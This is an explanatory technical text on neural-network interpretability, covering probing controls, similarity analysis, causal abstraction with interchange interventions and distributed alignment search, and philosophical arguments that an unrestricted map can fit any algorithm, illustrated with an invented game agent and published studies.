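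On a six-by-six board, the probes detected a material advantage and a threat of checkmate before training began. Hammersborg and Strümke suggested that the larger network, whose design passes information directly from layer to layer, preserved enough of the input for the probes to detect both concepts. A researcher who probed only the finished agent might have credited training with both. The random-label control would not have prevented this mistake, because its score was close to zero in every layer.

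All these probes look for concepts someone has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes a search for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the researchers used AlphaZero's training history to pick out complex positions and found candidate concepts without human labels. They kept only the concepts they could teach to another AI agent, then had four of the world's top grandmasters study examples. Teaching is a stricter check than decoding because a pattern in the activations must be of some use to a second player.

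### Checking that the probe hasn't done the learning

Even a linear probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much. They worked with ELMo, a language model, and trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from ELMo's internal state. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these random labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

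$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may arise because individual words are easier to recognise there.

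Other researchers have criticised the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same label in the control task, so the best way to do the task is purely to memorise the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on the control task and so looked like the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore hard to interpret. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to mean that we can't tell whether the probe has exploited irrelevant features.

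The control task would also work badly on the invented agent, because the agent handles so few kinds of item. Suppose its internal states form one tight cluster for each kind. A linear probe with 512 weights and a constant can generally reproduce any assignment of yes and no to up to 513 clusters. The probe's control accuracy would be close to 100% and its selectivity close to zero, whether or not the agent groups tools together.

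Testing the probe on kinds of item that were not in its training data would be more informative. The researcher can train it on stone and iron pickaxes, iron shovels, dirt and sticks, then test it on bronze pickaxes and the grey ornaments from the test battery. A probe that has memorised a list of items will have no entry for either, and one that detects grey heads will get both wrong.

A control can also target one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a language model's internal states from a written chain of reasoning will help the model when researchers copy them into another run. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same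 position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they picked up more than position.

For the invented agent, the researcher would shuffle the "tool" labels separately among grey-headed items and among all the others. Suppose there are 100 moments with a grey-headed item, 90 of them with a tool, and 100 moments with another item, 10 of them with a tool. A probe that detects only grey heads will be 90% accurate on both the real and the shuffled labels. A probe that is more accurate on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must be using other information.

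### Information that the agent does not use

No control of this kind shows that the agent uses what the probe has found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether probes can find information that a network doesn't need for its task. They trained language-processing networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored almost the same on networks trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

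Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which are lists of numbers learned for each word in earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%, still above chance, compared with 75% to 84% for matching networks with pretrained vectors. In artificial tasks, they found that networks could encode a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

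The invented agent could easily carry unused information too. It sees the sky, so a probe could probably distinguish day from night, even if the time of day didn't affect the agent's behaviour. A probe for "tool" might likewise succeed only because the network uses the picture of the item in some other calculation.

AlphaZero may represent a concept without using it. McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's evaluation of each position from six of Stockfish's concepts. One of them, imbalance, which scores the mix of pieces on each side, had almost no weight in the prediction by the end of training. Probes could still read it from the network's early layers, but not from the last one. This suggests that imbalance has no direct effect on the evaluation. The network might still use it in an intermediate step, as the preprint proposes, or in choosing moves, which this analysis didn't cover.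 A study of a Hex-playing agent from the same period examined both what the agent represented and what it used.

A method called amnesic probing tests for use by deleting what the probe reads. If $w$ is the list of the probe's weights, the researcher replaces each internal state $h$ by

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

Then $w\cdot h'=0$ for every state, so the probe has the same output whatever the agent is holding. A new probe may still detect the property elsewhere in the activations. If so, the researcher repeats the step until no linear probe does better than chance. If the agent still treats tools as before, it was not relying on the information the probes could read. Removing information this way is already an intervention, and it can also damage other information.

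On its own, a probe that beats its controls shows only that the agent's internal state separates the labelled situations in a form that the rest of the network could easily use. By running the same probe on each saved copy, the researcher can find when this separation appeared, and the probe's weights give a specific part of the state to intervene on. A failed probe is weaker evidence, as the small-board agent's weak representation of check suggests. If the invented agent reliably treats tools differently from other items, a failed probe shows only that its internal state doesn't distinguish them linearly where the researcher looked.

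### Comparing distances between states

A set of separate probes can show that the agent distinguishes tools from other items and iron from bronze, but not whether it treats an iron pickaxe as more like a bronze pickaxe than like a grey ornament. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares such relations directly. The researcher averages the agent's internal states for each kind of item and measures the distance between every two averages:

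$$D_{ij}=\lVert \bar h_i-\bar h_j\rVert.$$

The symbolic model also implies a set of distances. In the simplest version, the distance between two items is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 otherwise. The researcher then checks whether the two sets of distances agree. The table shows this comparison for four items, using invented measurements, and includes the grey-head rule as an alternative.

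| Pair | Distance in the agent | Predicted by "tool" | Predicted by "grey head" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe and bronze pickaxe | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey ornament and dirt | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Iron pickaxe and grey ornament | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Bronze pickaxe and dirt | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Iron pickaxe and dirt | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Bronze pickaxe and grey ornament | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation with the agent's distances is 0.96 for "tool" and −0.32 for "grey head", so these measurements favour the concept. There are only six pairs, so a researcher would want many more items before relying on the result. Unlike a probe, this method has no trained weights that could memorise the labels.

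Jaderberg and colleagues did something similar by eye. They plotted their agent's internal states using t-SNE, a technique that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Points from the same kind of situation, defined by features such as who held the flags and which room the agent was in, formed clusters. The baseline agent's clusters were less clear. Such a plot mainly shows which states are close neighbours, since t-SNE can distort the distances between clusters.

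Distances can also hide a fact that a probe would easily find. Suppose holding a tool changes one of the invented agent's activations by 1, while walking from daylight into a cave changes 100 others by 1 each. The first change moves the internal state a distance of 1, and the second a distance of $\sqrt{100}=10$. If the agent usually holds pickaxes in caves and dirt in daylight, the distances between items will mostly reflect the lighting. The researcher can avoid this by recording every item in the same set of scenes before averaging.

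## Checking the map by changing internal states

A probe reads one fact at a time, and a comparison of distances covers many facts at a single moment, but neither tracks changes in the agent over time. In the game, a pickaxe wears down as the agent digs but remains a tool until it breaks. As the agent's internal state changes, a good structural map should track both the pickaxe's wear and whether it is still a tool.

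### Preserving change over time

The requirement can be written as

$$h(F(s,a))=T(h(s),a).$$

The letter $h$ now stands for the structural map, and $s$ for the internal state.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the pickaxe example |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | The agent's internal state | The 512 activations while it holds a half-worn iron pickaxe |
| $a$ | What happens next, including what the agent then sees | A long dig |
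| $F(s,a)$ | The internal state that the network moves to | The 512 activations after the dig |
| $h$ | The structural map | Returns "iron pickaxe, tool, half worn" for $s$ |
| $T$ | The symbolic model's rule for how a description changes | Turns that description into "iron pickaxe, tool, nearly broken" |

On the left-hand side, the researcher lets the network run and then reads its new state. On the right-hand side, the researcher reads the old state and uses the symbolic model to work out what should come next. The condition holds if both routes give the same description for every state and every event. Mathematicians say that the two routes commute.

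Suppose the map returns "iron pickaxe, not a tool, nearly broken" after the dig. In the symbolic model, digging never turns a tool into something else, so the condition fails. If nearly broken pickaxes are rare in the researcher's data, a probe for "tool" could have this fault and still score well on average.

The condition is not enough by itself. A map that returns "tool" for every state satisfies it if $T$ never changes the description, so the researcher also has to check that the descriptions are right. The map may also track something the agent ignores, such as the time of day, and still match a symbolic model of the clock perfectly.

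The researcher has to change the internal state to find out whether the agent uses what the map reads. The condition has the same form as before, but an intervention replaces the event. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) call an equation of this kind the fundamental rule of abstraction. They treat several published definitions, including those based on interventions, as special cases of it.

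### Swapping part of the state

Causal abstraction is the relation in which a symbolic model correctly predicts what the network does under matching interventions. A researcher can test for it on the invented agent in six steps:

1. Write the symbolic model. The agent has a full inventory and two lots of the same item in separate slots. The kind of item determines a variable, Tool, which is yes or no. If Tool is yes, the agent leaves the items apart, and if it is no, the agent stacks them.
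2. Choose a base input, such as two small piles of dirt.
3. Choose a source input, such as two iron pickaxes.
4. Swap. Run the network on the pickaxes and copy the part of its internal state that, according to the map, holds Tool. Then run it on the dirt with that part overwritten by the copy.
5. Make the same change in the symbolic model. The item is still dirt but Tool is now yes, so the model predicts that the agent will leave the piles apart.
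6. Compare this prediction with what the agent does.

The swap is called an interchange intervention. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, illustrates it with addition. The base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47. The symbolic model has a variable for carrying the one, which is 1 in the base and 0 in the source. Replacing the base's 1 with the source's 0 changes the symbolic model's answer from 42 to 32, so a language model that carries the one in the same way should also answer 32 after the corresponding swap.

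Copying values from a real run has an advantage over adding noise or setting activations to zero, because the network sometimes produces the copied values. But the copied values and the rest of the state may form a combination that never occurs in ordinary play.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested pairs on which the prediction is correct. If $D$ is the set of pairs, $N(b,c)$ is what the network does on base $b$ after a swap from source $c$, and $M(b,c)$ is what the symbolic model predicts, then

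$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{|\{(b,c)\in D:\ N(b,c)=M(b,c)\}|}{|D|}.$$

An exact abstraction requires agreement for every input and every intervention the definition covers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that networks rarely meet this ideal, so researchers report a degree of accuracy instead.

### Learning which directions to swap

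The fourth step requires knowing which part of the state to copy. In early methods, researchers tried groups of neurons, but a network may spread a variable over many neurons and use each of them for several variables.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network of two neurons that computes "and". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. The activations are

$$s_1=x_1\cos20^\circ-x_2\sin20^\circ,\qquad s_2=x_1\sin20^\circ+x_2\cos20^\circ,$$

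and the output is "true" when $s_1+s_2-1.8>0$. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The symbolic model has one variable for each input and outputs "true" when both are true.

With $(0,1)$ as the base and $(1,1)$ as the source, swapping the first variable makes both variables true, so the symbolic model predicts "true". But if the researcher copies the first neuron, the network computes $0.60+0.94-1.8=-0.26$ and outputs "false", so it seems not to follow the symbolic model.

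The researcher has copied the wrong thing, because the network rotates its inputs by 20° and so each neuron mixes the two inputs. The first input lies along the direction $r=(\cos20^\circ,\sin20^\circ)$, because $r\cdot s=x_1$. If the researcher copies only the component along $r$, the state changes from $(-0.34,\,0.94)$ to $(0.60,\,1.28)$. The sum is then $0.60+1.28-1.8=0.08$, and the network outputs "true" as predicted.

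In a larger network nobody knows the right directions in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues proposed, learns them. For the invented agent, let $R$ be a table of numbers with 512 rows and $k$ columns, where each column is a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. The swap is

$$s'=s_{\text{base}}+R\,(R^{\top}s_{\text{source}}-R^{\top}s_{\text{base}}).$$

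$R^{\top}s$ is a list of $k$ numbers that give the state's position along the chosen directions. The formula replaces these numbers in the base state with those from the source state and leaves everything at right angles to the chosen directions unchanged.

The search starts with random directions. For each training pair, it performs the swap, compares the agent's action with the symbolic model's prediction, and adjusts $R$ slightly to make the predicted action more likely. The network's parameters stay fixed. DAS can improve only by finding directions that affect the action, whereas a probe is trained to match a label whether or not the agent uses the information.

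The researcher still has to choose $k$ and where in the network to search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns the number of directions. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) chooses the location by first comparing how swaps at many places affect the output, then running DAS only where the effects look most like those in the symbolic model. On a multiple-choice task, this came close to the accuracy of a full search and ran about 20 times faster.

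Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on two tasks. In one, a small network received four items $w,x,y,z$ and had to judge whether $w=x$ and $y=z$ were both true or both false. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by one word, for example "mammal" instead of "dog". For each task, DAS found directions with 100% IIA for a symbolic model that computes the relation first and then the answer.

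Closer analysis showed that the directions in the first network represented the relation "$w$ equals $x$" itself, and the researchers could not break them down into separate representations of $w$ and $x$. In the language model, however, they could break down the apparent representation of "dog implies mammal" into two representations, one for each word.

The same thing could happen with the invented agent. Suppose the directions for Tool hold the identity of the item. Copying them from an iron pickaxe to dirt then makes the agent treat the dirt as an iron pickaxe, so it leaves the piles apart, as predicted. To detect this, the researcher can copy the same directions from a pickaxe to a shovel in a scene where the agent must choose something to dig with. Both items are tools, so the value of Tool doesn't change and the agent should still use the shovel as a shovel. If the agent starts to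 dig stone with the shovel, the swap has copied more than Tool.

### Four hundred pairs

Suppose a researcher has found directions for Tool and tests them on 20 types of item, ten of which are tools. Each item can be the base or the source, which gives $20\times20=400$ ordered pairs. The agent does what the symbolic model predicts on 372 of them, so the IIA is 93%.

A map whose directions had no effect on the agent would still score 50% on this test, provided the agent behaved correctly with all 20 items. This is because in 200 of the pairs, both items are tools or neither is, so the symbolic model predicts that the swap will make no difference. If only three of the 20 items were tools, the same map would score 74.5%.

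A score of 93% is well above 50%, but all 28 failures involve the bronze pickaxe. It is the source in 20 pairs and the base in 20, including one pair where it is both, so it appears in 39 pairs in total. Accuracy is $11/39$, or 28%, on those pairs and 100% on the other 361.

| Role of the bronze pickaxe | Pairs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Source, with any item as the base | 20 | 0 |
| Base, with another tool as the source | 9 | 1 |
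| Base, with an item that is not a tool as the source | 10 | 10 |

When a bronze pickaxe is the source, the copied directions make the agent stack even iron pickaxes, which suggests that they mark bronze as something other than a tool. When a bronze pickaxe is the base, the agent nearly always stacks it, even after receiving the value "tool" from another item, so something else in the state probably also makes the agent stack bronze. The ten correct predictions in the table's last row are weak evidence for the map, because the agent would have stacked the bronze pickaxes without any swap.

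If the researcher had left out the bronze pickaxe, the test would have had 361 pairs and an IIA of 100%. Adding more items could also hide the problem. With 100 types of item, the bronze pickaxe would occur in 199 of 10,000 pairs, and the same failure rate on those pairs would give an overall IIA of about 98.6%.

So a map has the same coverage problem that Ruiz saw in test batteries. Chang and colleagues write that high accuracy supports a correspondence "on the evaluated pairs" but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. Their method uses one set of pairs to find the match, a second to choose settings and a third to compute the final score. This guards against directions that fit only the training pairs, but not against errors on cases missing from all three sets.

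The number of ordered pairs also grows as the square of the number of situations, so the 1,200 combinations in the wider test battery would give $1200^2=1{,}440{,}000$ pairs. The researcher therefore has to choose which pairs to test, and should report the accuracy for each material and each role as well as the average.

### Unit tests for concepts

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned several of Fodor's conditions into pass-or-fail tests for image-recognition networks. Each simple, generated picture combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge, which made 18 classes with invented names. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They trained five networks on 1,000 pictures per class. Three of the networks had already been trained on other images.

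In their first, behavioural test, the researchers generated pictures that differed in one concept and were otherwise as similar as possible. The networks named about 98% of them correctly. The researchers then made training harder by giving each class its own colour 99% of the time. When colour no longer matched the class, the pretrained networks still scored about 75%, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

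The second test was whether the networks represent "horizontal" in the same way whatever the shape. Lovering and Pavlick trained a linear probe for layout on some classes and tested it on others. Probes trained on each layout with only one shape and one kind of edge were right about 75% of the time on new classes, and probes trained on more varied classes did better. For the third test, they removed the direction that best separated the layouts, using the same kind of deletion as amnesic probing. The probes then mostly failed to read the layout but could still read the shape and the edge, so the networks largely passed.

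The fourth test checked whether the classifier that named the pictures used the information the probes had read. If it did, removing layout should have forced it to guess the layout while still getting the shape and edge right. All five systems failed. The classifier's accuracy on the removed concept stayed far above chance, so it seemed to rely on something other than what the probes had read. When the researchers removed more directions, accuracy fell on all the concepts, including those they had meant to keep.

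Lovering and Pavlick suggested that a network might represent "dax" as a single unit alongside "oval" and "horizontal", and name the picture from that unit alone. They looked for signs that earlier layers build the class from its parts. The networks recognised the parts before the classes, but in most networks the mistakes about parts and classes on individual pictures did not match until the last layer, so the result was inconclusive.

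The removal method may also be at fault. It deletes only linear information, and the main results come from deleting one direction. If a network stores the layout along several directions, the classifier can use those that remain. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledged that they could not tell whether the representation was flawed or the deletion had failed, and left the question of causality open. They also tested the network together with the tools for reading and deleting concepts, so the same network might pass with better tools.

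### Planning in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck for good. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that played Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. Its designers had given it no explicit model of the game for looking ahead, but it behaved as if it planned. For example, it solved more levels if it had to wait a few steps before moving.

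The researchers proposed two concepts that an agent could plan with, each defined for every square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers recorded whole games and labelled the squares afterwards.

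Linear probes were trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 others. Each probe took as input only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given the picture of the board, so the agent had computed something about its own future moves that was not easy to read off the board.

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To steer the agent onto the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

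| What the researchers tried to redirect | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, using the probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent, using random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box, using the probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box, using random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the agent uses both concepts. The control matters because random vectors sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases, and their success rate varied widely between sets. Each percentage covers 200 levels, but the researchers made these by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so they amount to fewer than 200 independent tests.

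Unlike a swap, this kind of intervention adds a fixed vector, which can push the activations to values they never normally take. It also tests only whether the agent follows a route the researchers chose, not how often a complete symbolic model of planning would predict the agent's moves. However, the outcome was a whole solved level. The researchers had to repeat the "never" part of the intervention at every step, and interventions on the invented agent may need the same repetition because that agent sees its inventory again at each step.

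Bush and colleagues also came close to answering Ruiz's question about when in training a concept appears. They saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps. Copies whose probes scored higher also tended to solve more extra levels when they had time to wait. The internal and behavioural evidence for planning therefore appeared at about the same stage.

### Addition with months

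Swaps can also distinguish between two symbolic models that give the same answers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Earlier work had found that language models represent the months in a circle, so the model might move six places round it. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

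The researchers used DAS to locate the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the final step of layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time. Immediately after that step, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and shortly afterwards the IIA for the answer reached 100%. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs at that step. Probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

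To test the second model directly, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the internal state from one kind of question into another. For example, copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". At the best layer, this worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months it worked about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly. Copying in the other direction, from months to addition, produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100 as correct.

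The second result is hard to explain if the model only moves round a circle of 12 months, because sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March but produced different numbers after the swap. Even when the model got a month wrong, as with twenty months after October, the swap recovered the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions, so the model had done the addition and then failed to convert the result to a month.

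Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in one part of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that part to zero reduced it only to 86%.

The circle of months exists in the model's internal states, and a probe easily finds it at the word for the month, but the model does not appear to use it to compute the sum. The study covers one language model and does not explain how the model turns 14 into February. Its method would be a good way to test the pickaxe claim. A researcher could learn the directions for Tool in scenes about stacking and then copy them between scenes about repair. If dirt with the value "tool" ended up in the repair recipe, that would be stronger evidence of a single concept than another success with stacking.

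### Networks with a known mechanism

In all these studies, nobody knew the network's real mechanism in advance. To check the methods themselves, researchers have built networks whose mechanisms they know. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small networks of the type that language models use. Most of them carry out a short program, and the researchers decided beforehand which part of the network would do each step.

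An earlier training method swaps internal states during training and rewards the network for matching the program. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained this way reached 100% IIA on the parts matched to the program, but other parts still affected the output. For example, one unmatched part could add an amount that another subtracts. The two cancel out whenever both come from the same input, so swapping the matched parts never reveals their effects. The new method also swaps the unmatched parts and penalises any change in the output.

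Researchers can run the same check on a finished agent. After swapping the directions for Tool, they can swap other parts of the state between two items that should lead to the same action. If the action changes, the symbolic model is missing something, even if the IIA for Tool is perfect.

Gupta and colleagues then used 16 of their networks to compare five methods for finding which connections carry out the program. The best method tests connections by intervening on them, and only one of the other four was statistically indistinguishable from it. They did not test DAS, which would require networks with a built-in direction for each variable. They warned that their networks are very small and run one program each, so success on them may not carry over to larger models.

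Mueller and colleagues included one network with a known mechanism in their benchmark. The network's task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection inside the mechanism above one outside it. Random rankings scored 0.44 and the best method scored 0.81. Measuring the exact effect of swapping each connection on its own scored only 0.28. They suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of several together. If the invented agent marked tools in two places and either was enough, swapping one at a time would change nothing, so both would look unimportant.

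The part of the benchmark that tests DAS uses ordinary language models, so the symbolic models are hypotheses and the score is IIA. DAS did best overall. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Swapping the whole state at one position |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer to a multiple-choice question | 94% (100%) | 77% (100%) |
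| Position of the answer in the list | 77% (91%) | 46% (68%) |
| Carrying the one in two-digit addition | 54% (65%) | 35% (45%) |

The right-hand column is a useful control because it shows that, at the best layer, copying everything transfers the answer perfectly without isolating any variable. Position is a better test because the letters also change in some pairs, so a swap that copies the letter along with the position gives the wrong answer.

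Mueller and colleagues suggest that the scores for carrying may be low because the models have no carry variable, or because they represent it in a way that linear directions cannot capture. Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama builds up a sum from components that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or more numbers fits the first explanation, but they did not look for a carry, so the question is open. The benchmark also leaves out every question that a model answers wrongly, so a high score doesn't show that the symbolic model explains the model's mistakes.

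*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a later competition on the same benchmark, in which methods with nonlinear components substantially improved on the earlier results for locating variables. This may mean that some variables do not lie along straight directions. However, a more flexible map can also more easily score well when the correspondence is spurious.

For the pickaxe claim, the researcher could build known cases, as the tester did for the battery with scripted agents. The researcher would train one network to make its stacking and repair decisions through a chosen direction for Tool, and another to make them through a direction for grey heads. If "tool" scored high under DAS in both networks, the test pairs would need more conflict cases before the researcher used them on the real agent.

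## Deciding which structure and which maps are allowed

More conflict cases make it harder for a map to pass, but they may not be enough if the researcher can choose any map. A flexible enough map can make almost any network appear to follow almost any symbolic model. Philosophers noticed this problem long before deep networks existed.

### Why an unrestricted map proves nothing

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we learn only the physical world's structure through perception, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that we would then know almost nothing about the world. In mathematics, a relation is a list of which things go with which, so any collection with enough things has a relation with the desired pattern.

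For example, we can give five stones the structure of a family of five by matching each stone to one person and saying that one stone "begets" another whenever the first stone's person is a parent of the second's. Someone who knows only that some relation gives the stones this structure knows nothing about them except their number. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite state machine. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B each minute for seven minutes, starting in A. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because outside influences keep changing it slightly, so we can define A as the rock's states in minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7, and B as its states in minutes 2, 4 and 6. The rock then goes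 through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does.

A researcher could do the same with the invented agent. If no two of 1,000 recorded moments have the same 512 activations, a table can assign "tool" to whichever moments the researcher likes. Such a map is right about every recorded moment, but all its information about tools came from the researcher.

### Counting the labellings

A smaller example shows how much a structural requirement can rule out. Suppose a toy agent has only eight internal states, and the symbolic model has three yes-or-no variables: whether the agent holds a tool, whether its inventory is full and whether it is at home. The three variables allow $2^3=8$ descriptions. If each state gets a different description, the number of possible labellings is

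$$8!=8\times7\times6\times5\times4\times3\times2\times1=40{,}320.$$

Now suppose the agent repeats a routine that cycles through all its states in the order $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_7$, and the symbolic model has a rule that cycles through the descriptions in the order $d_0,d_1,\dots,d_7$. The map must preserve this cycle, so if it labels $s_0$ as $d_3$, it must label $s_1$ as $d_4$, $s_2$ as $d_5$ and so on. The first label determines the rest, which leaves eight of the 40,320 possible labellings.

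This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researcher could have chosen a different rule. There are $7!=5{,}040$ rules that run through all eight descriptions in a single cycle, and each has eight labellings that preserve it. Since $5{,}040\times8=40{,}320$, every labelling preserves one of these rules. A researcher who picks the labelling first can therefore always write down a rule that fits, and one who starts with any of the 5,040 rules can always find a labelling that fits. Success shows only that the agent has a cycle of eight states, which is Newman's objection again. A rule with two separate cycles of four would fail, because no labelling can turn one cycle into two.

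The researcher can narrow the choice by adding requirements. If the game's records show which description is correct in $s_0$, only one labelling is left. A second event can also narrow the choice to one. Suppose this event moves the agent from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and from $s_1$ to $s_0$, and does nothing in the other six states, and the symbolic model's rule for it exchanges $d_0$ and $d_1$. Of the eight labellings, only the one that labels $s_0$ as $d_0$ preserves the rules for both events.

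### Counterfactuals and use

David Chalmers argued against Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions in other circumstances, such as after a different input. Putnam's definition covers only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done if someone had kicked it in minute 3.

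Chalmers found that requiring counterfactuals alone was still too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial could implement any automaton without inputs. He therefore also required the automaton's state to have several parts, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system. These physical parts must affect one another as the automaton's parts do. Swapping part of a network's internal state directly tests such a requirement.

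In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea added the condition that a correspondence between internal states and the world helps to explain behaviour only if the system exploits it. For Shea, this means that later processing must be sensitive to the relation between the internal states, and the matching relation in the world must matter to what the system is doing. One of his examples is the place cells in a rat's brain, which are active when the rat is in particular locations. Cells for nearby locations tend to activate one another, and the rat appears to use these connections to plan routes.

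Suppose one of the invented agent's activations increases with a pickaxe's wear, and the agent takes whichever pickaxe gives the lower value. The agent then exploits the match between the order of these values and the order of wear. A researcher might also combine the other 511 activations into a complicated formula that ranks pickaxes by wear. If nothing later in the network depends on that ranking, Shea's condition excludes it.

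Both repairs assume that we know what the system's parts are. In a network, one variable may be spread over many neurons, and such a network would not meet Chalmers's requirement if each part had to be a separate group of neurons. The researcher therefore has to allow some ways of recombining activations, such as the rotations that DAS uses, but allowing too many brings the original problem back.

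### A map that fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the interventions in causal abstraction do not prevent this. They considered maps that can rearrange a layer's internal states in any reversible way, however complicated. Their theorem concerns any algorithm for a task and any neural network that meets five assumptions:

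1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all possible screen images can.
2. Different inputs never produce the same internal state in any layer.
3. In every layer, there is an internal state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

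Under these assumptions, there is always a map with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, if the network's numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

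The conclusion is weak because it also holds for an absurd algorithm. This algorithm first checks whether the name of the item in the agent's hand has an odd number of letters. It then looks up whether "odd" means "leave apart" or "stack" for that item, and acts accordingly. It always gives the same answer as the Tool class. So if the agent always acts correctly and meets the other assumptions, some map will show that it counts letters.

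The map can do this because the internal state still identifies the input. It can represent "odd" with one new variable and store everything else in the leftover neurons. When the researcher swaps "odd", the map has to turn the result back into an internal state, and it can be built to produce one that leads to the action the letter-counting algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting, since the map requires perfect information about the network and the states involved.

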